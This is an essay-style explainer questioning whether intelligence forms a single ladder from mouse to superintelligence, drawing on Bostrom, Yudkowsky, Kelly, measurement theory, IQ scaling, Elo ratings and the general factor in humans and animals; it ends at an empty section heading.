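# Intelligence as a Single Scale, and the Limits of Ladder Analogies to Superintelligence

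## The ladder from mouse to superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly in connection with artificial intelligence (AI), and they often explain it with a picture of a ladder or a line. A mouse sits low down, a chimpanzee higher, people higher still, and future machines as far above people as people are above mice. The picture makes the idea easier to grasp because everybody has some notion of what a person can do that a mouse cannot, even though nobody can describe what a superintelligence would think. It also suggests that intelligence comes in amounts, like height, that amounts far greater than people have are possible, and that more is always worth having.

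### Good's definition and Bostrom's

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

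The first step seems sound. If people designed the machine, and it designs better than they do, then it can presumably improve on itself. But Good's definition does not specify how large each improvement will be. Suppose every new machine adds half as much as the one before it added. The improvements then continue forever, but their total never reaches twice the first. An explosion therefore requires room for improvement above the first machine and gains that do not shrink too quickly, and the definition guarantees neither.

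In the passages that organism.earth transcribes, Good describes the computers of his day as faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative, so he did not treat them as simply lower than people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Good's passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) and builds on it. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it has conscious experience. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), requires an intellect to be far ahead of even the cleverest people in almost all fields, among them creative scientific work, wisdom and dealing with others.

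He also used the earlier version to exclude companies and the scientific community from superintelligence. They can do things that no single person can, but he argued that they are not intellects and are worse than one human brain at many tasks. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of the online book *What Is Intelligence?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas rejects the usual sequence in which AI passes from narrow to general to super. He holds that humanity is already collectively superintelligent and that individual people are "only smart-ish", since most city dwellers could not explain how a flush toilet works. The disagreement is partly over words, but it affects where people belong on the ladder. Their rung is much higher if it represents everything people can do together rather than what the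 best single person can do.

### The line from mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, drew the best-known version of this ladder for his lectures and describes it in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He starts with the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He calls this scale parochial and draws a second one. The mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near its left end, with the village idiot right next to Einstein, and the line continues to the right.

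Yudkowsky's main reason for the spacing is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are "engine tweaks", whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs from either by much more. He drew the diagram to stretch his audience's idea of how clever a mind could be, so that they would imagine something like a Jupiter Brain, a science-fiction computer the size of a planet, at the right-hand end instead of a very bright physicist. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein ought to be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributes the disagreement to the books he read as a boy, and admits that arguing from planet-sized brains in novels is generalising from fictional evidence.

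Bostrom uses the same line to make a forecast. In a TED talk excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, he imagines AI research taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. A few moments later, AI passes Ed Witten, the physicist who stands in for Einstein. Bostrom compares this progress to a train that does not stop at Humanville station. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander describes a version of this argument that had once convinced him, in which AI might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

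The drawing is used both to forecast how quickly AI will get from the village idiot to Einstein and to suggest how much space lies above Einstein. The forecast can fail even if that space is enormous, since getting from the village idiot to Einstein might still take decades of work. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he misjudged how long AI would take to cover that stretch, but he did not regard this as a concession about the space above it. The forecast depends on the human range being narrow. One argument for a narrow range is that human brains are nearly identical, but Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, found this argument only "superficially plausible".

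It is also unclear what the distances on the line measure, which is a more basic difficulty. When Yudkowsky's essay appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, one commenter, in the thread *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, told him he had undersold his point, because mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. This helps him less than it seems to, because if sharing these parts were enough to put two minds close together, the mouse would be close to Einstein. The gap between them on the drawing must therefore come from some other measure, presumably of what they can do. Another commenter refused to treat intelligence as a scalar, meaning a quantity that a single number can express.

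Bostrom is open about the missing measure. He writes the speed of an intelligence explosion as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom's equation sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The equation treats intelligence as a quantity that grows at some rate, but Bostrom calls it "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to quantify the terms. The line from mouse to superintelligence doesn't need quantities either if its purpose is to correct the belief that Einstein marks the end of the scale. For that, it needs only the order of its points and the possibility of further points to the right. The forecast also requires distances between the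 points, because "a few moments later" is a claim about how far apart they are.

### The great chain of being

People ranked minds on a single scale, with some above their own, long before anyone thought of building a mind. Aristotle wrote in his *History of Animals* that nature passes from lifeless things to living ones by steps so small that nobody can say where the boundary lies. In *Generation of Animals* he ranked animals by how complete their offspring are at birth, with those that bear live young above those that lay eggs. Later writers called this arrangement the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. Neoplatonist and then medieval Christian thinkers extended it upward into the great chain of being, which ran from matter through plants, animals and people to the ranks of the angels, who were minds without bodies, and finally to God. People linked the animals to the angels, since they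 had bodies like the former and reason like the latter.

The American historian Arthur Lovejoy wrote the standard history, *The Great Chain of Being*, in 1936. He traced the chain to three principles that ancient philosophers had held separately and later ones combined: every kind of thing that could exist does exist (plenitude), no gaps separate neighbouring kinds (continuity), and the kinds form an order from lowest to highest (gradation). Two of his observations bear on the modern ladder. First, Aristotle did not insist on a single ranking. He saw that an animal superior in one respect may be inferior in another, but his successors settled on one line. Second, eighteenth-century writers began to treat the chain as a path that beings climb over time, rather than as a fixed inventory of creation.

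That century also produced something very close to Yudkowsky's drawing. In Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man* (1733–34), superior beings watched Isaac Newton explain the laws of nature, admired such wisdom in an earthly creature, and "shew'd a Newton as we shew an Ape". Pope puts the greatest scientist of the age next to the ape, with the interesting part of the scale above him.

Two writers have said that talk of superintelligence inherits the great chain of being. Kathryn Hume, in an essay that New Savanna's *AI yanks the chain (the Great chain of Being)* (2018) quotes at length, finds the old hierarchy beneath most of the founding stories about the future of AI, even though futurists and atheists tell them. In these stories, life moves from single cells through plants, animals and chimpanzees to *Homo sapiens*, and then to a transhuman superintelligence that sheds its body and so takes roughly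 the place angels once held. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses Bostrom's graph as his example in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium. He calls it a ladder, parallel to the ladder of existence that people believed in before Darwin. He argues that biology has abandoned that older ladder because every species alive today descends from an equally long line of successful reproduction. A cockroach is therefore as highly evolved as a person in his view, and the tree of life is better drawn as a disk with all living species around the rim.

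The ladder's origin in the medieval chain of being does not make it false. The Greek atomists had poor reasons for believing in atoms, but they were right that atoms exist. Kelly is also right that living species have been evolving for equally long, but species with equally long histories can still differ in any particular ability. Horses move faster than bacteria, for example. Whether some creatures are more intelligent than others depends on what they can do, which Kelly's disk does not show. The modern ladder also improves on the chain, because medieval thinkers ranked beings by perfection, a mixture of power, goodness and nearness to God, whereas Bostrom's definition concerns only cognitive performance.

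The history does remove one kind of support for the ladder, which is that many people find it obvious that minds form a line with a place above ours still to be filled. If they would find this obvious whether or not it were true, because people in their culture have ranked minds this way for two thousand years, then its obviousness is not evidence for it. Anyone who uses the ladder in an argument has to support it some other way.

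### Three claims in one picture

What needs support is not a single thesis. The ladder runs together at least these:

1. Minds can be ranked on one scale.
2. The scale has no ceiling near human level.
3. A higher place on the scale brings correspondingly more power to get things done.

They are independent, as cases from outside psychology make plain.

A single scale can have a maximum, and the best existing examples can be very close to it. Any two gold bars can be ranked by purity, for example, but purity cannot exceed 100 per cent, and refiners already sell gold that is 99.99 per cent pure.

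An ordering can have endless room at the top without being a single scale. Cardboard boxes are an example, if one box counts as bigger than another when the other fits inside it. There is no biggest possible box, or at least none close to the size of the boxes people own, yet a fishing rod case and a hatbox can't be ranked if neither fits inside the other. Mathematicians call this a partial order, as opposed to a total order, in which every pair can be ranked. A crate that holds both the rod case and the hatbox is still bigger than either. A superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would be something like the crate. His definition compares machines with humans domain by domain, and a machine far ahead in all of them would outrank people on any sensible weighting of the domains. Rejecting the single scale is therefore not enough to reject superintelligence. Bostrom himself expects early AIs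 to have very different strengths and weaknesses from people, though he thinks they could eventually overcome the weaknesses.

Moving up a single scale with no upper limit does not always bring more power. For example, people can be ranked by how many digits of pi they have computed. But about forty digits are enough to compute the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of a hydrogen atom, and the next trillion are of no use to an engineer.

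A small improvement can also add a lot of power when a scale is close to its maximum. Suppose a job takes a thousand steps and one wrong step ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about one job in 23,000, while one who gets each step right 99.99 per cent of the time will finish about nine in ten. Both are close to the 100 per cent limit on accuracy, but only the second can, for practical purposes, do this kind of work.

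Kelly is unusual among critics in attacking the three claims one by one. He disputes the single scale by arguing that intelligence has many dimensions. He disputes unlimited growth by arguing that no physical quantity is infinite, and asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit. The question is fair, but the premise about infinity does little to answer it, since a finite limit can still be far above human intelligence. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, names two things that he thinks no machine will ever do, however intelligent. They are breaking the laws of physics and computing a function that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. A believer in superintelligence can accept both limits, since they also apply to people and leave open how far above people the best physically possible mind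 would be.

Kelly disputes the claim about power, using the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because this also requires experiments, and experiments on living things take time. Yudkowsky instead starts with how badly people use the evidence and the hours they already have. He calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, and nobody comes close. The two positions are not strictly incompatible. Research on ageing might be slow partly because mice take years to grow old and partly because people are slow to think of the right experiment, and a better mind would help much more with the second delay than with the first. The relative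 size of the two delays depends on the field, and it will be different in mathematics, which doesn't require experiments on animals.

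## What it takes for an attribute to be a quantity

The line from mouse to superintelligence places minds at certain distances from one another, and whether those distances mean anything depends on what kind of attribute intelligence is. Measurement theory studies when numbers can represent amounts of an attribute and when they can only rank things by it. One thing can have more of an attribute than another even if there is no fact about how much more. If intelligence is like that, the order of the points on the line could be correct even though the gaps between them mean nothing.

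### Orders and scales

An attribute that comes in more and less must at least have an order. The psychologist Joel Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, gives the standard definition of a total order, which puts three conditions on a relation such as "greater than":

- It is transitive: if a is greater than b, and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c.
- It is asymmetric: if a is greater than b, then b is not greater than a.
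- It is connected: of any two different levels, one is greater than the other.

The order of places in a queue is transitive, asymmetric and connected. A partial order, such as ordering boxes by whether one fits inside another, is transitive and asymmetric but need not be connected.

Numbers can convey more than order. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by how much information their numbers carry. He wrote after a British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens proposed counting any assignment of numerals by rule as measurement, then asking how much the numerals could be changed without losing that information. The numbers on football shirts can be exchanged freely because they only identify players, but his other three kinds of scale allow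 fewer changes.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that leave the scale intact | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Rank | Any change that keeps the order | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Rank and size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Rank, differences and ratios, with a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

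Finishing places in a race give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so the runner in second place may be one stride behind the winner or an hour behind. Differences in Celsius can be compared. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit. Stevens's principle, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates, was to use only those statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another, because a statistic that changes reflects the choice of numbers rather than the thing being measured.

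Stevens classified intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they could come close to interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, but without a zero, neither "twice as intelligent" nor "a thousand times as intelligent as a person" has any meaning.

### How testers make an IQ score

The intelligence quotient (IQ) was originally a real quotient. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests work differently. Testers give the test to a large sample of people of the same age and find how far each person's result lies from the average. They express this distance as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely results spread). Macmillan's *Converting Scores for Purposes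 of Comparison*, an appendix to a psychology textbook, gives the formula for the widely used Wechsler tests:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Testers set the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 so that scores would look like the old quotients. They also fit the results to a normal distribution, or bell curve, so each score corresponds to a rank. Someone who does better than about 84 per cent of the sample gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98 per cent gets 130.

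People dispute whether this makes IQ an interval scale. Riot IQ, a company that sells an IQ test, maintains that the difference in intelligence between 80 and 90 is the same as that between 110 and 120, though it agrees that nobody can form ratios of IQs. Stevens was less sure. A version of his 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standard scores among the interval scales with a question mark after them. His doubt seems right to me, because the gaps are equal only because testers chose a bell curve, and a different curve would have produced different gaps from the same ranks.

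An IQ is a rank among people, and no population could contain the rank that an IQ of 10,000 implies, so "an IQ of 10,000" has no meaning. IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts a score of 200 at 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, about 1 person in 76 billion scores that high, and only about a ninth that many people are alive. If testers ranked everybody on Earth, the person in first place would score about 195, however far ahead of second place she was. An IQ of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the mean, and the formula assigns it to one person in a number with more than 94,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

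The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023), in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, makes the same point about an IQ of 500, which nobody can score however many questions they get right. He finds it "very questionable" that debates about an intelligence explosion often treat intelligence as a scalar that a mind can have arbitrarily much of, like mass. IQ scores have an upper limit because the population is finite and the test has a limited number of questions. Togelius attributes the limit to IQ tests being ordinal, which is not quite right, because a ranking can be extended indefinitely. A mind that answered every question correctly would get the same score whether it was slightly or enormously better than the best person.

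Bostrom does not base his case on IQ either. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines somebody establishing that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He writes that we would have no idea what it could do, and that it might be less generally intelligent than an ordinary adult. It might consist of special-purpose algorithms that solve typical test questions with superhuman efficiency and do little else. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, quotes this passage. Togelius objects to how testers build the scale. Bostrom's objection would apply even to a scale with no upper limit, because doing well on IQ questions is a sign of other abilities in people but may not be in machines.

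James Flynn, who studied changes in test results over time, argued in Cato Unbound's *Measuring Two Different Things* (2007) that getting test items right is close enough to real-world competence to imply an absolute scale, not just a ranking. For vocabulary, a tester could count the words someone can define, from zero upward. The difference matters when everyone improves, because ranks can stay the same. During the twentieth century, performance on IQ tests in many countries rose by about three points a decade, and testers kept resetting the average to 100. The same performance that scored 100 by 1950 standards would have scored about 85 by 2000 standards.

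### Combining several scores

Most IQ tests add up results from several subtests, and adding requires weights. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, take two tests.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 63.3 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 66.7 |

With equal weights, A ranks first. If task 2 counts double, B ranks first, although neither system has changed. A leads whenever task 1 carries more than 40 per cent of the weight, so anyone who calls A more intelligent has decided how much each task should count.

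Ordinal scores make the problem worse. If the numbers on task 2 record only rank, a tester may relabel 70 as 90 and leave 50 alone, because 90 is still more than 50. B then wins by 75 to 70, even with equal weights. This is why Stevens warned that averages of ordinal scores are wrong to the extent that the steps between the scores are unequal. He did not want to ban such averages, because they had often led psychologists to fruitful results.

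Among people, the correlations between tests suggest a natural set of weights, those of the general factor. MIRI sees no obvious reason to expect an equally informative number for machines, but Bostrom's argument may not need one. According to MIRI, he regards the single dimension as a simplification and accepts that one could represent a mind by its capability profile, which lists a score for each ability. A third system that scored 95 and 75 would beat both A and B under any weights.

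MIRI also prefers a version of the intelligence explosion, by the philosopher David Chalmers, that avoids the word "intelligence". Chalmers applies Good's argument to programming ability and assumes that various reasoning abilities will rise with it. This removes the problem of weights, but MIRI lists the added assumption as an open question. Chalmers also still treats programming ability as a quantity.

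### Michell's objection

Even a single ability might not be a quantity. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) argues that psychologists who claim to measure an attribute must both show that it is quantitative and build procedures to estimate how much of it somebody has. By 2008 Michell was accusing the field of doing only the second. He calls psychometrics, the science of mental testing, "pathological" because psychometricians accept an untested hypothesis without noticing that it is untested. He partly blames Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals by any rule, which lets psychologists measure intelligence without asking whether it has amounts.

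The magnitudes of a quantity can be added as well as ordered. Any two lengths add up to a third, and if one length is greater than another, some further length makes up the difference. Michell works out how much this adds to order by comparing ratios. If a is at least as great as c, and b is no greater than d, the order alone implies that the ratio a:b is at least as great as c:d. If b is instead greater than d, the order alone doesn't determine how the ratios compare. Michell shows that the possible comparisons divide equally between these two cases, and concludes that "order is half of quantity".

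The ladder's best-known claim is that a superintelligence would be as far above a person as a person is above a mouse. Order alone cannot establish this. Suppose that a superintelligence ranks above a person, a person above a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee above a mouse. If there are ratios between them, it follows that the ratio of superintelligence to mouse exceeds the ratio of person to chimpanzee. The ranking does not determine whether the ratio of superintelligence to person equals the ratio of person to mouse, so anyone who claims that it does needs evidence about amounts.

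Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why psychometrics is not pathological*, replied that Michell's charge misses item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists use to analyse tests. The simplest, the Rasch model, sets a person's ability θ against a question's difficulty δ:

probability of a correct answer = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here e is about 2.718. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success, which rises to 73 per cent for someone one unit above it and 88 per cent for someone two units above. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so a good fit seems to be evidence that differences in ability are real.

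Michell answers that testers often discard the questions that fit badly, so a good fit shows little. Michell (2004) also argues that the claim to measure depends entirely on an assumption about how errors are distributed. If psychologists removed every source of error, each person would answer all questions up to some difficulty correctly and fail all harder ones, and the results would give only a ranking. Michell finds it paradoxical that better observation would destroy the measurement, and compares this to planets vanishing when the haze in front of a star clears.

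The comparison is not decisive, because the same is true of weight, which is a quantity. A perfect balance shows only which of two objects is heavier, while a shaky one is right more often when the difference is large. But you can check that weight is a quantity by putting two objects in the same pan, and nobody knows the equivalent for abilities. Michell's more modest demand is therefore still reasonable. He wants a psychological theory that explains what would make one question require exactly twice the ability of another. He also wants tests of the comparisons that order alone doesn't settle, such as whether an able person does better on a hard question than a less able person does on an easier one.

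In his later work, Michell goes further, arguing that psychological attributes are probably only ordinal. Cristian Larroulet Philippi (2024), in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, illustrates this with depression. If one patient is worse than another because of anxiety, and a third is worse again because of suicidal thoughts, the two steps may differ in kind, and if so, there is no fact about which is bigger. The same could be true of the steps in intelligence from mouse to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to person. But Larroulet Philippi does not think the argument refutes those who hope for quantitative measurement, since they need not accept Michell's description of the attribute. Temperature, too, was at first understood only as a matter of degree, and scientists took centuries to get from instruments that only ranked it to thermometers. He adds that it is now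 up to the optimists to make their case.

Rough talk of amounts can still be useful in the meantime. MIRI imagines a Sumerian merchant, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. He is roughly right, even though he has no unit of knowledge and his term covers many different things. His prediction succeeds because people could later check it against things they can count or use, such as books and medicines. Talk of rising machine intelligence can succeed the same way.

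### Rescaling a ceiling away

A ceiling can disappear when somebody changes the numbers. Suppose three systems answer 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent of questions correctly. On this scale there is a ceiling at 100 per cent, and the improvements shrink from 9 points to 0.9. Now convert each accuracy p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

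Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to odds of 9 to 1, 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, and the natural logarithms of these odds are 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithms keep the order of the probabilities, but the steps between them are nearly equal, and each further nine adds about 2.3, without limit.

Chess ratings work in this way. Under the Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, player A's expected score against player B depends on the difference between their ratings, R:

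expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The Elo formula is the Rasch model in different units, with an opponent in place of a question. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player with an expected score of 90 per cent against an opponent is rated about 382 points higher. The gap grows to 798 rating points at 99 per cent and 1,200 at 99.9 per cent. The ratings have no upper limit, even though nobody can score more than 100 per cent.

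Elo ratings are meant to form an interval scale. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, so a rating of 2,800 does not mean that a player is twice as good as one rated 1,400. Differences between ratings do give testable predictions. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, then A should score about 76 per cent against B and 91 per cent against C. Statistical tests have found that weaker players do somewhat better than the formula predicts, so the scale's intervals are only approximately equal. Such tests at least provide the kind of evidence that Michell asks for.

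Rescaling can also create a ceiling. If h is a height in metres, the number h / (1 + h) rises with height but never reaches 1. This does not make height bounded, because height is measured on a ratio scale and the conversion destroys its ratios. Converting metres to feet preserves the ratios, and a limit of two metres is still a limit in feet. On an ordinal attribute, however, any set of numbers that keeps the order is as good as any other, so whether the attribute counts as bounded depends on which numbers are chosen.

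Rescaling does not change whether a best possible system exists. If some system could answer every question correctly, its log-odds would be infinite, but no rescaling would put another system above it. If every system makes some mistakes and a better one is always possible, there is no best system, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Another way to compare differences in accuracy is by their effects. Suppose a bank's software handles a million payments and each mistake costs £10. Going from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy saves £900,000, and going from there to 99.9 per cent saves only another £90,000. For a job of a thousand steps in which one mistake ruins the whole job, the second improvement matters far more, because it raises the share of jobs completed from almost none to more than one in three. Converting accuracy to log-odds changes none of these effects.

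If each of Good's machines adds half as much intelligence as the one before it added, their total intelligence approaches a limit. But if intelligence is merely ordinal, "half as much" has no meaning, and the machines could equally well be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, without limit. To find out whether they amount to an explosion, one would have to know what each machine can do that the previous one could not, and how long it takes to build the next.

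## Whether intelligence has one dimension

A mind has many abilities, and being better at one need not mean being better at the others. Kelly points out on The Technium that squirrels can remember for years where they buried several thousand acorns, which no person can do. He lists eight animals, including a parrot, a gorilla, an octopus and a blue whale, and maintains that nobody has evidence for ranking them by intelligence. Zoologists have measures for many kinds of animal thinking, but no single measure that covers them all. Kelly concludes that there is "no ladder of intelligence" and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

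Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He expects Bostrom to reply that one-dimensional intelligence is only a simplification, but he thinks the argument depends on it, especially where Bostrom expects AI to pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Davis agrees that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a man and a mouse. But he denies that AI must therefore cross the smaller gap faster, partly because researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking that everybody shares.

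Put together, the objection runs as follows:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately.
2. If abilities vary separately, minds cannot be ranked in one line.
3. The case for superintelligence requires minds to be ranked in one line.
4. So the case for superintelligence fails.

Kelly argues for the first two premises. The third is a stronger version of Davis's claim that important parts of Bostrom's argument lose force. The first premise is a question of fact, and psychologists have more than a century of data on it.

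### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that psychologists have since found overwhelmingly positive correlations between tests in every population studied, and that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores. Psychologists call this component the general factor, or g.

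They find it by factor analysis, which splits the variation in each test into a part that it shares with the other tests and a part peculiar to it. The simplest version assumes that

score on test i = λᵢ × g + a part specific to test i

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on g. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with visual puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with the puzzles. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for the puzzles reproduce all three correlations. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for, so the shares here are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about 50 per cent on average. Three tests are too few to check the model, because three loadings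 can fit almost any three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so it's possible that no set of loadings will fit the data.

A general factor of intelligence, g, has held up well as a description of people's abilities. Krakauer cites a study in which the general factors from separately designed test batteries correlated with one another above 0.95, and others in which g predicted education, job performance and health. Most psychologists now place several broad abilities below g, such as acquired knowledge and the ability to reason about new problems, with narrower skills below those. Kelly's first premise is therefore true of people if it means that their abilities are not perfectly correlated, but not if it means that they vary independently.

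The correlations do not show that the mind contains one general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916. If the mind has 100 small, independent processes and every test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests share about 25, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests produce a general factor that accounts for about 55 per cent of the variance, well within the range found in people, even though these hypothetical minds have no general ability. Other theorists suggest that abilities start out separate and help one another to grow, as reading does with vocabulary. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. The dispute is over psychological g, since almost everybody accepts the statistical regularity.

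A strong general factor does not rank people in a single order, either. If scores on the ten tests in Thomson's example follow a bell curve, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people scores higher than the other on all ten is 2 in 11. In the other pairs, each person scores higher on at least one test, so someone has to weigh the tests against one another to call either person more intelligent.

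The general factor also describes only differences between people. Nearly every adult can follow a conversation in a noisy room, and an ability that everyone has to the same degree doesn't contribute to any correlation. But such an ability can matter a great deal when comparing people with a machine that lacks it.

### The comparison with strength

Alexander thinks "intelligence" is still a useful word despite these problems, because other useful words have similar ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he considers the claim that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother. It means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and squeezing a grip meter. One word can cover all of these because people who are better at one tend to be better at the others. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger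 may have no answer, since one might box better and the other lift more. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or winning fights, people could fairly stop using the word "stronger".

By this standard, intelligence does about as well as strength. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and 0.76 between right-hand and left-hand grip strength. If scores follow a bell curve, then in about 24 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of people, the person with the higher verbal score has the lower mathematics score, compared with 22 per cent for the same kind of reversal between right and left grip strength.

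Alexander's argument refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If one mind does better than another at mathematics, writing, planning and every other tested ability, "smarter" is a reasonable word for the difference. But this use of the word depends on correlations between abilities, and those correlations were found in a particular group of minds. Alexander extends them to other species by observing that people do better than chimpanzees, cows and fish on both halves of the SAT. This is weak evidence, because those animals can't take a written exam. Finding out whether abilities correlate across species would require tests that animals can take.

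### Animals

Psychologists had been trying to do that for decades when William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell published *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology* (1969). They complained that their colleagues compared whatever animals were convenient, typically rats, cats and monkeys, and treated the results as steps on the way to human intelligence. Because rats are not the ancestors of cats, nor cats of monkeys, an improvement from one to the next cannot show how learning evolved, however reliable the measurements. Like Kelly's disk of living species, this is an argument about descent, and it leaves open whether monkeys solve more problems than rats.

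In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the British psychologist Euan Macphail proposed as a null hypothesis that all vertebrates other than humans are equally intelligent, and argued that no experiment had refuted it. Even an intelligent animal may fail a test because it cannot see the signals well, has no use for the reward or cannot make the required movement. In one standard test, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and the experimenter then repeatedly switches which one does. Early experiments suggested that rats adapt faster with each switch and fish do not, but later experimenters got goldfish to improve too.

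Macphail's hypothesis survived largely because alternative explanations are hard to rule out, which does not show that fish and monkeys are equally intelligent. If the hypothesis were true, it would undermine Yudkowsky's drawing more than Kelly's objection does. Macphail exempted humans, whose advantage he attributed to language, so his ladder would have only two rungs, with the mouse and the chimpanzee together on the lower one.

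Later researchers looked for a general factor directly. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) trained 56 mice on five learning tasks chosen to make different demands on the senses, movement and motivation. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) compared species instead of individuals. They counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and getting at hidden food in 62 primate species. The counts were correlated across species, even after corrections for confounding factors, and species with high counts tended to have larger brains.

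These studies address different questions. A general factor among mice means that a mouse that does well in a maze will probably do well on other tasks. That could be true even if octopuses beat all mice at half of the tasks. The primate study compares species directly, and it suggests that primate species can be roughly ranked on one scale. But primates are closely related and have similar hands, eyes and social lives, so the result may not extend to Kelly's list, which includes a whale and an octopus.

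Alexander goes further and argues that, apart from specialised instincts such as bird navigation, an animal's range of skills depends mostly on how many neurons it has and how long it has to learn. Davis counters that nobody knows how brain size relates to intelligence across animals, because nobody has a useful way to compare their intelligence. On present evidence, Alexander is probably right about monkeys and apes, and Davis is probably right about Kelly's list of eight.

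### The general factor in AI models

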